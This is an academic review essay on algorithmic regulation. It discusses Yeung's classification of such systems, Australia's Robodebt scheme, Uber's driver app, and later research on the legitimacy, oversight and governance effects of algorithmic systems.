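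Challenging a system at the design stage can correct a fault for everyone it would affect. On appeal, a court usually reviews only the decision in front of it, so a claimant can win while the system keeps making the same mistake about others. But people seldom know in advance that a system will harm them, and an adaptive system may change after they have examined it. Some faults also appear only in use. For example, Sweden's public employment service wrongly stopped the benefits of about 70,000 unemployed people. A report quoted in Hildebrandt (2019), in *From Text-Driven Law to Data- and Code-Driven Regulation*, says that officials began to investigate after noticing that expected letters to claimants had not gone out. Early challenge is therefore best seen as an addition to appeals.

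### Who gains power?

A system can treat each individual tolerably and still shift power toward those who run it. Critics usually object to opacity, meaning that outsiders cannot see how the system reaches its results. The philosopher John Danaher argued that opacity makes "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, illegitimate. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity alone is not enough, and that opaque government is illegitimate when it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of the obligations owed to them. It adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by such obligations in the relevant way, so critics need a different argument against them.

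The first half of this reply is persuasive. Few people would object to a spam filter just because they cannot follow its calculations. The second half matters less for the systems discussed here, because the paper concerns a hypothetical political system overseen by an algorithm, whereas a welfare agency that uses software is still a public authority with a duty to give reasons. It is more useful to ask which right the secrecy undermines than whether a system is opaque.

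The right to a remedy is often at issue. The campaigner Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, arguing among other things that the force had not properly considered whether the software was biased. His expert could not test the software because the manufacturer kept the details confidential. The High Court found "an air of unreality" in the argument and noted the lack of firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal disagreed and called it a serious issue of public concern. Smuha uses the case to show how a claimant can lose for lack of evidence that only the other side or its supplier could provide.

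Secrecy sometimes has a good reason. Poland's STIR system looks for signs of tax fraud in bank data, and the authorities can freeze a company's account based on its results. Fraudsters would benefit from knowing its risk indicators. But anyone who discloses them without authority faces up to five years in prison under Polish law, and companies with frozen accounts have been unable to challenge the algorithm's results themselves. Letting a judge examine the indicators in private would protect the secret while harming the companies much less.

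Control can also pass to private suppliers. The London borough of Hackney worked with the firms Ernst & Young and Xantura on a system to identify children at risk of maltreatment. When researchers asked for its operating manuals, the council refused, citing Xantura's commercial interests. Yeung describes how the data company Palantir began work on the English health service's Covid-19 datastore in March 2020 for £1. A four-month extension in June cost £1 million, and a two-year contract in December cost £23 million. Yeung argues that a state comes to depend on a supplier as it builds its work around the supplier's software, and that the supplier can then charge more.

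In theory, a government could require openness and fair procedure in the outsourcing contract. The legal scholar Jody Freeman, whom Yeung cites, identifies three signs that outsourcing is especially risky: the quality of the service is hard to specify, its users are vulnerable, and the motive for outsourcing is ideological rather than practical. Welfare systems nearly always have the first two. Yeung objects that Freeman assumes a government that wants to protect the public. The British government released its Covid datastore contracts, heavily redacted, only hours before a court case over them was due to begin.

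### Robodebt

These questions can be applied to Australia's Robodebt scheme, the subject of a Royal Commission that reported in 2023. From 2016, an automated system compared tax records with welfare records to find people who had been overpaid. Yeung attributes the scheme to the tax office, but the welfare agency ran it, using the tax office's data. Almost half a million people received unlawful debt notices, and there were at least three reported suicides.

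The system miscalculated fortnightly earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records covered a whole year, so the system spread the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The A$13,000 total would average A$500 a fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, despite having reported everything correctly.

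Robodebt probably does not meet Yeung's long definition. It had a goal set in advance, used computation to generate knowledge, albeit poor knowledge, and made decisions. But it relied on annual tax records, not data collected continuously in real time. It may also fail the refinement condition, because its debts were presumed correct, which left little means of detecting when the system needed correcting. Robodebt does meet the shorter definition that Ulbricht and Yeung use, as well as Smuha's. It did great harm without machine learning or forecasts. Under Yeung's classification, it would be a system with a fixed standard that used historic data and sent its notices automatically.

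The legitimacy questions are more revealing. The goal of paying people the right amount was reasonable, and the legal standard was fixed. The failure began with the inference, because the system treated an average as a record of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The calculation discarded the one fact that mattered, which was when the person had earned the money. The system was not judging people by their resemblance to others, since the earnings were the person's own.

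The remedy also failed. Yeung argues that the system's defaults favoured the agency, leaving each recipient to prove a mistake and persuade an official to correct it. Many recipients were desperately poor, and some had disabilities or mental illness. Having an official check the sums would not have helped much, because the arithmetic was right. To prevent these mistakes, the agency would have had to obtain evidence of fortnightly earnings before claiming a debt, which would have made each case slower and more expensive.

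## What later researchers did with the scheme

Three collections developed the discussion of algorithmic regulation. The first came out of a London workshop in 2017 and includes Lodge and Mennicken's chapter on whether such systems are new. The second is the book Yeung and Lodge edited for Oxford University Press in 2019. According to Regulatory Frontlines, the book's eleven essays treat algorithms as a way for regulators to find the sites that most need their attention. Yeung's own chapter classifies objections to the systems rather than the systems themselves. People may object to how a system reaches its decisions, to the results, or to the use of their data to predict behaviour and personalise services. An objection to the process can hold even when the results are good, because a system can fail to treat people with dignity without harming them materially.

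The third collection was the special issue of *Regulation & Governance*. Ulbricht and Yeung learned that they were both interested in algorithmic regulation at an academic retreat in October 2017. They organised conference panels on it in Lausanne in July 2018, then put out a wider call for papers. The journal printed the issue in January 2022, though several articles had been online since 2020.

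Some contributors refined Yeung's concept, some proposed related concepts, and others wrote about how to control algorithms. Of the last group, Tobias Krafft, Katharina Zweig and Pascal König offer another way to classify systems. According to Ulbricht and Yeung, the three treat the person whose data a system processes as an employer and the system as an agent that may fail to serve that person's interests. The greater the risk of harm from such a failure, the stricter the oversight should be. This would separate a spam filter from a benefits system even if both had the same form in Yeung's scheme.

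### A finer framework, applied to Uber

Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht extend Yeung's scheme most fully in their study of Uber, *Extending the framework of algorithmic regulation* (2020). They keep the three stages of the control loop but rename information gathering "representation", standard setting "direction", and behaviour modification "intervention". They also divide each stage further, drawing on research into how institutions measure and classify people. Ulbricht and Yeung list several of the new terms, including feature selection, data point production, interpretation modes, incorporation and excorporation.

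The first three terms concern representation. A system cannot record everything about a driver, so somebody selects features, such as location or passenger ratings. Measuring those features produces data points, which the system then interprets. Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht (2018) had sketched much of this reasoning in *Algorithmic social ordering*, an earlier conference paper that used the older names for the stages. They distinguish simple if-then rules, statistical models trained on examples, and optimisation procedures that recommend the best course of action. Yeung's choice between records and predictions covers only part of this process. Two systems may both respond to records even though one measures a car's speed and the other collects passengers' opinions of the driver.

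Direction begins with turning a goal into something a computer can measure. "Customer satisfaction" is too abstract to program, but a 5% increase in users over 40 is specific enough. Developers therefore have to choose indicators, which may be objective or subjective, and absolute or relative to other people. Eyert and colleagues add that algorithmic systems easily combine stable general goals with adaptive standards beneath them. This often makes Yeung's first choice hard to apply, because the answer depends on which level a researcher looks at.

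Uber passengers rate drivers out of five stars by any criteria they like, so the company partly delegates standard setting to its customers. Driving that earned five stars last month may not earn them today, because the standard can change without a manager or the software changing it. Yeung's choice between fixed and adaptive standards has no obvious place for this kind of change. Eyert and colleagues also consider what Uber apparently left out of its standards, such as drivers' health and happiness and the effects on the environment.

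In their 2018 paper, Eyert and colleagues are most critical of Yeung's third choice, the distinction between automatic sanctions and human involvement. They call it useful but say it "reveals little about how behaviour is actually modified". Their own analysis starts from two terms borrowed from the sociologist Bruno Latour. A "program" is anything that steers somebody in the desired direction, and an "anti-program" is anything that pulls the other way. If Uber wants more cars on the road, a driver's wish to go home is an anti-program that the app has to overcome.

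Incorporation and excorporation seem to describe where the influence lies. Eyert and colleagues give the example of an Amazon wristband that vibrates when warehouse workers put goods on the wrong shelf. They call this excorporate, because the influence comes from an object outside the worker, but say it lends itself to quick incorporation. Presumably the worker soon forms the right habit and needs the vibration less.

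Two features of the Uber app show what the third choice misses. The app suggests a route, so drivers do not need to know the streets. Eyert and colleagues point out that Uber does not disclose its criteria, and that the route could be the shortest or the one that displays the car to the most people. The app also tells drivers who are about to log off that demand is high and urges them, "Make more money, don't stop now!" The message exploits loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

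Uber's route suggestion and its log-off message are both recommendations under Yeung's scheme, because the driver makes the final choice. But they work differently and call for different remedies. Uber could make the route suggestion fairer by publishing its criteria. Publishing the log-off message would achieve nothing, because drivers can already read it. The objection to the message is that it exploits a known weakness. The message is evidence of what Uber tried to do, but not of how many drivers stayed on the road because of it.

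The study also describes how the app changes the job. The Weizenbaum Institute reports that drivers gain some flexibility about when and where they work, but without the rights and benefits of older kinds of employment. In Ulbricht and Yeung's summary, drivers have little room for professional discretion or everyday resistance, and they find it harder to build trust or organise. A reader could not infer these effects from the app's classification as, say, reactive and automatic.

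The finer framework also helps to identify what a dispute is about. Eyert and colleagues observe that many privacy debates are about which data a company needs, while some people have asked Facebook for more categories so that they could describe their gender. Both disputes concern representation, whereas arguments over whether nudges are acceptable concern intervention and would not be resolved by better data.

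The extra detail makes the possible forms harder to list. Yeung's three choices give eight forms, which fit on one page, whereas the finer framework allows far more combinations. In 2018 Eyert and colleagues hoped that comparative research would identify typical combinations, and they said that the framework's usefulness still had to be shown in empirical work. A single case can show that the distinctions are informative, but it can't show which combinations are common.

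### What the algorithm replaced

Yeung's scheme describes a system as it is. Gritsenko and Wood (2022), in *Algorithmic governance*, looked instead at what changes when algorithms are introduced into an existing governance arrangement. They started from the political scientist Jan Kooiman's three modes of governance. In hierarchical governance, an authority imposes rules from above. In self-governance, organisations regulate their own conduct. In co-governance, people or organisations cooperate toward a shared purpose.

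Gritsenko and Wood chose one problem to represent each mode. They compared the problems by whether people set the rules in advance or worked them out as they went along, and by how much "commitment" each problem required, meaning the time and resources that those governing it spent on coordination.

| Problem | Earlier mode | Change in the rules | Change in commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | Hierarchical: the state sets a limit and the police enforce it | The rules were already set in advance, and software now applies them | Falls, because police no longer have to watch the road |
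| Disinformation | Self-governance: media companies follow their own standards | Companies move from judging material afterwards to filtering it by preset rules | Little change |
| Sharing rides and rooms | Co-governance: people rely on trust and favours | Terms built into a platform replace informal norms | Falls, because ratings replace the work of building relationships |

Co-governance changes in both respects, which fits the researchers' conclusion that algorithms affect it most. In all three cases, they found a shift toward governance by design, where software arranges people's options beforehand.

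In the speeding case, enforcement changed a lot while the standard stayed the same. Using a 2008 study of European countries, Gritsenko and Wood report that British traffic police brought speeding cases through the courts, whereas cameras led to a fixed penalty notice sent to the vehicle's registered keeper. They compare the notice to a company's invoice. The keeper can contest it, but the authorities aim first to collect the money efficiently and second to discipline the driver. In Yeung's terms, this system is fixed, reactive and automatic, but that description leaves out the change from a legal accusation to something like a bill.

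The ride- and room-sharing platforms Uber and Airbnb use algorithms to match strangers or set prices. Freegle, where people give away unwanted goods, and the meal-sharing site MamaBake mostly let people find and message one another directly. Gritsenko and Wood say that Freegle and MamaBake keep the main features of co-governance. If they are right, going online does not by itself replace cooperation with preset rules, and much of that change comes from algorithmic matching.

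Still, the study illustrates a theory more than it tests one, because Gritsenko and Wood selected cases that typified each mode and relied on existing research. The disinformation case begins with American journalists, who follow a voluntary code of ethics, and ends with Facebook and Twitter, so part of the difference may come from comparing newspapers with social networks. The change within the networks is better evidence. At first their staff investigated users whom others had reported, but later the companies built rules into algorithms that removed or flagged material automatically.

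Gritsenko and Wood also argue that a person can rethink a criterion while considering an unusual case, whereas a machine-learning system applies the boundary it has already learned and changes it only after receiving feedback or new training data. On this argument, Yeung's adaptive standard is still a preset rule at the moment of each decision, even if it changes every minute, and so differs from an official's discretion.

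### What users notice

Eyert, Gritsenko and their co-authors mostly studied how systems steer people. In *Same, same, but different!*, Festic (2020) interviewed people subject to this steering about "algorithmic selection", the automatic ranking or choosing of information, as in search results and product recommendations. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer brings prepared topics but can follow up on the answers.

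Festic compared four areas of life: information, recreation, commercial transactions and socialising. For each, Festic examined how much people used such services, how important they thought them, whether they knew that algorithms were selecting what they saw, whether they knew of any risks, and how they coped with those risks. People were more aware of both the selection and the risks when using information services than in the other three areas, where Festic found a significant lack of knowledge. Ulbricht and Yeung suggest that public controversies over Google and Facebook may have contributed to the greater awareness around information services.

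These findings suggest that a recommendation is most likely to work unnoticed when people take a list of products for a neutral catalogue, because they do not realise there is any advice to reject.

Interviews can show how people think about a service but not how common each attitude is, so Festic (2022), in *Internet Use in Algorithmized Digital Societies*, added an online survey and tracked the internet use of a representative sample of Swiss users. The research also covers more than Yeung's concept because it includes the unintended steering effects of algorithms.

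### A skeleton, by its author's own account

Ulbricht and Yeung accept that the concept of algorithmic regulation cannot explain a particular system without help from other theories. They also say that it starts from the intentions of developers and designers rather than the experience of users. A researcher who follows it closely when studying Uber will therefore examine the company's aims before the drivers' experience.

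Their other main criticism is that the concept largely takes the supply of data as given. Ulbricht and Yeung compare data to a factory's raw materials. Algorithmic regulation mostly covers what happens inside the factory, with little on who gathered the materials or how they arrived. They add that the comparison is too neat, because systems often process data into new data, which they then process again. The omission matters for classification. Robodebt used historic data, but that label does not show that the records were annual when the law required fortnightly figures.

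Ulbricht and Yeung reply that the thinness is not necessarily a drawback, because a concept that assumes so little lets lawyers, security researchers and media scholars each add what they need and still have something in common. The special issue supports this to some extent. Johns and Compton applied ideas about jurisdiction to the UN's disaster maps, and Bellanova and de Goede applied the study of infrastructure to security programmes.

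Yeung is judging her own concept here, and Ulbricht co-wrote the Uber study that extends it. This makes their criticisms more credible, since they had little reason to exaggerate them. Their praise needs more outside support than the special issue can give, because the issue drew its contributors from panels and a call for papers on this subject.

It is also doubtful how much of the three-stage structure is Yeung's own. Eyert and colleagues trace it to a 2001 framework by Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, and describe Yeung as building on that framework. Yeung added the definition of algorithmic regulation and the choice between two options at each stage. Later researchers found these choices most in need of revision, while the three stages have held up better. Bellanova and de Goede could not fit risk flags neatly into the two options at the third stage, and Eyert and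 colleagues thought those options explained little about how influence works.

### Using the classification and merely citing it

Citations of Yeung's article are a poor measure of how much researchers use the eight forms. A work uses the classification if it places a system on one side of at least one of the three choices, or argues that a choice is badly drawn. Orrù treated European passenger screening as pre-emptive, and Bellanova and de Goede argued that a choice is badly drawn. Gritsenko and Wood did neither. They only mention the split between reactive and pre-emptive systems as one of several existing typologies, before turning to Kooiman's modes.

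Other researchers dispute Yeung's definition but not her forms. Fortes, Baquero and Restrepo Amariles (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Risks and Algorithmic Regulation*, object that Yeung originally covered only regulation through algorithms. They say that she and Ulbricht later widened the concept to include the regulation of algorithms, as well as processes that involve no decision. They are right about the regulation of algorithms, but the second part of their claim goes too far, because Ulbricht and Yeung still place the UN's maps outside Yeung's conception on the grounds that the maps make no decisions.

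Fortes and colleagues prefer a broad concept of regulation that does not require intent. They acknowledge that anything affecting behaviour would then count as regulation. This would include navigation apps that accidentally crowd a side street, but Yeung's eight forms would be hard to apply to them because nobody set a standard for the street.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) responds to Danaher's argument about opacity, so it bears on legitimacy rather than on how to classify systems. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) is more relevant to Yeung's scheme because it models adaptive regulation, but its results concern how well adaptation works and do not undermine the distinction between adaptive and fixed standards.
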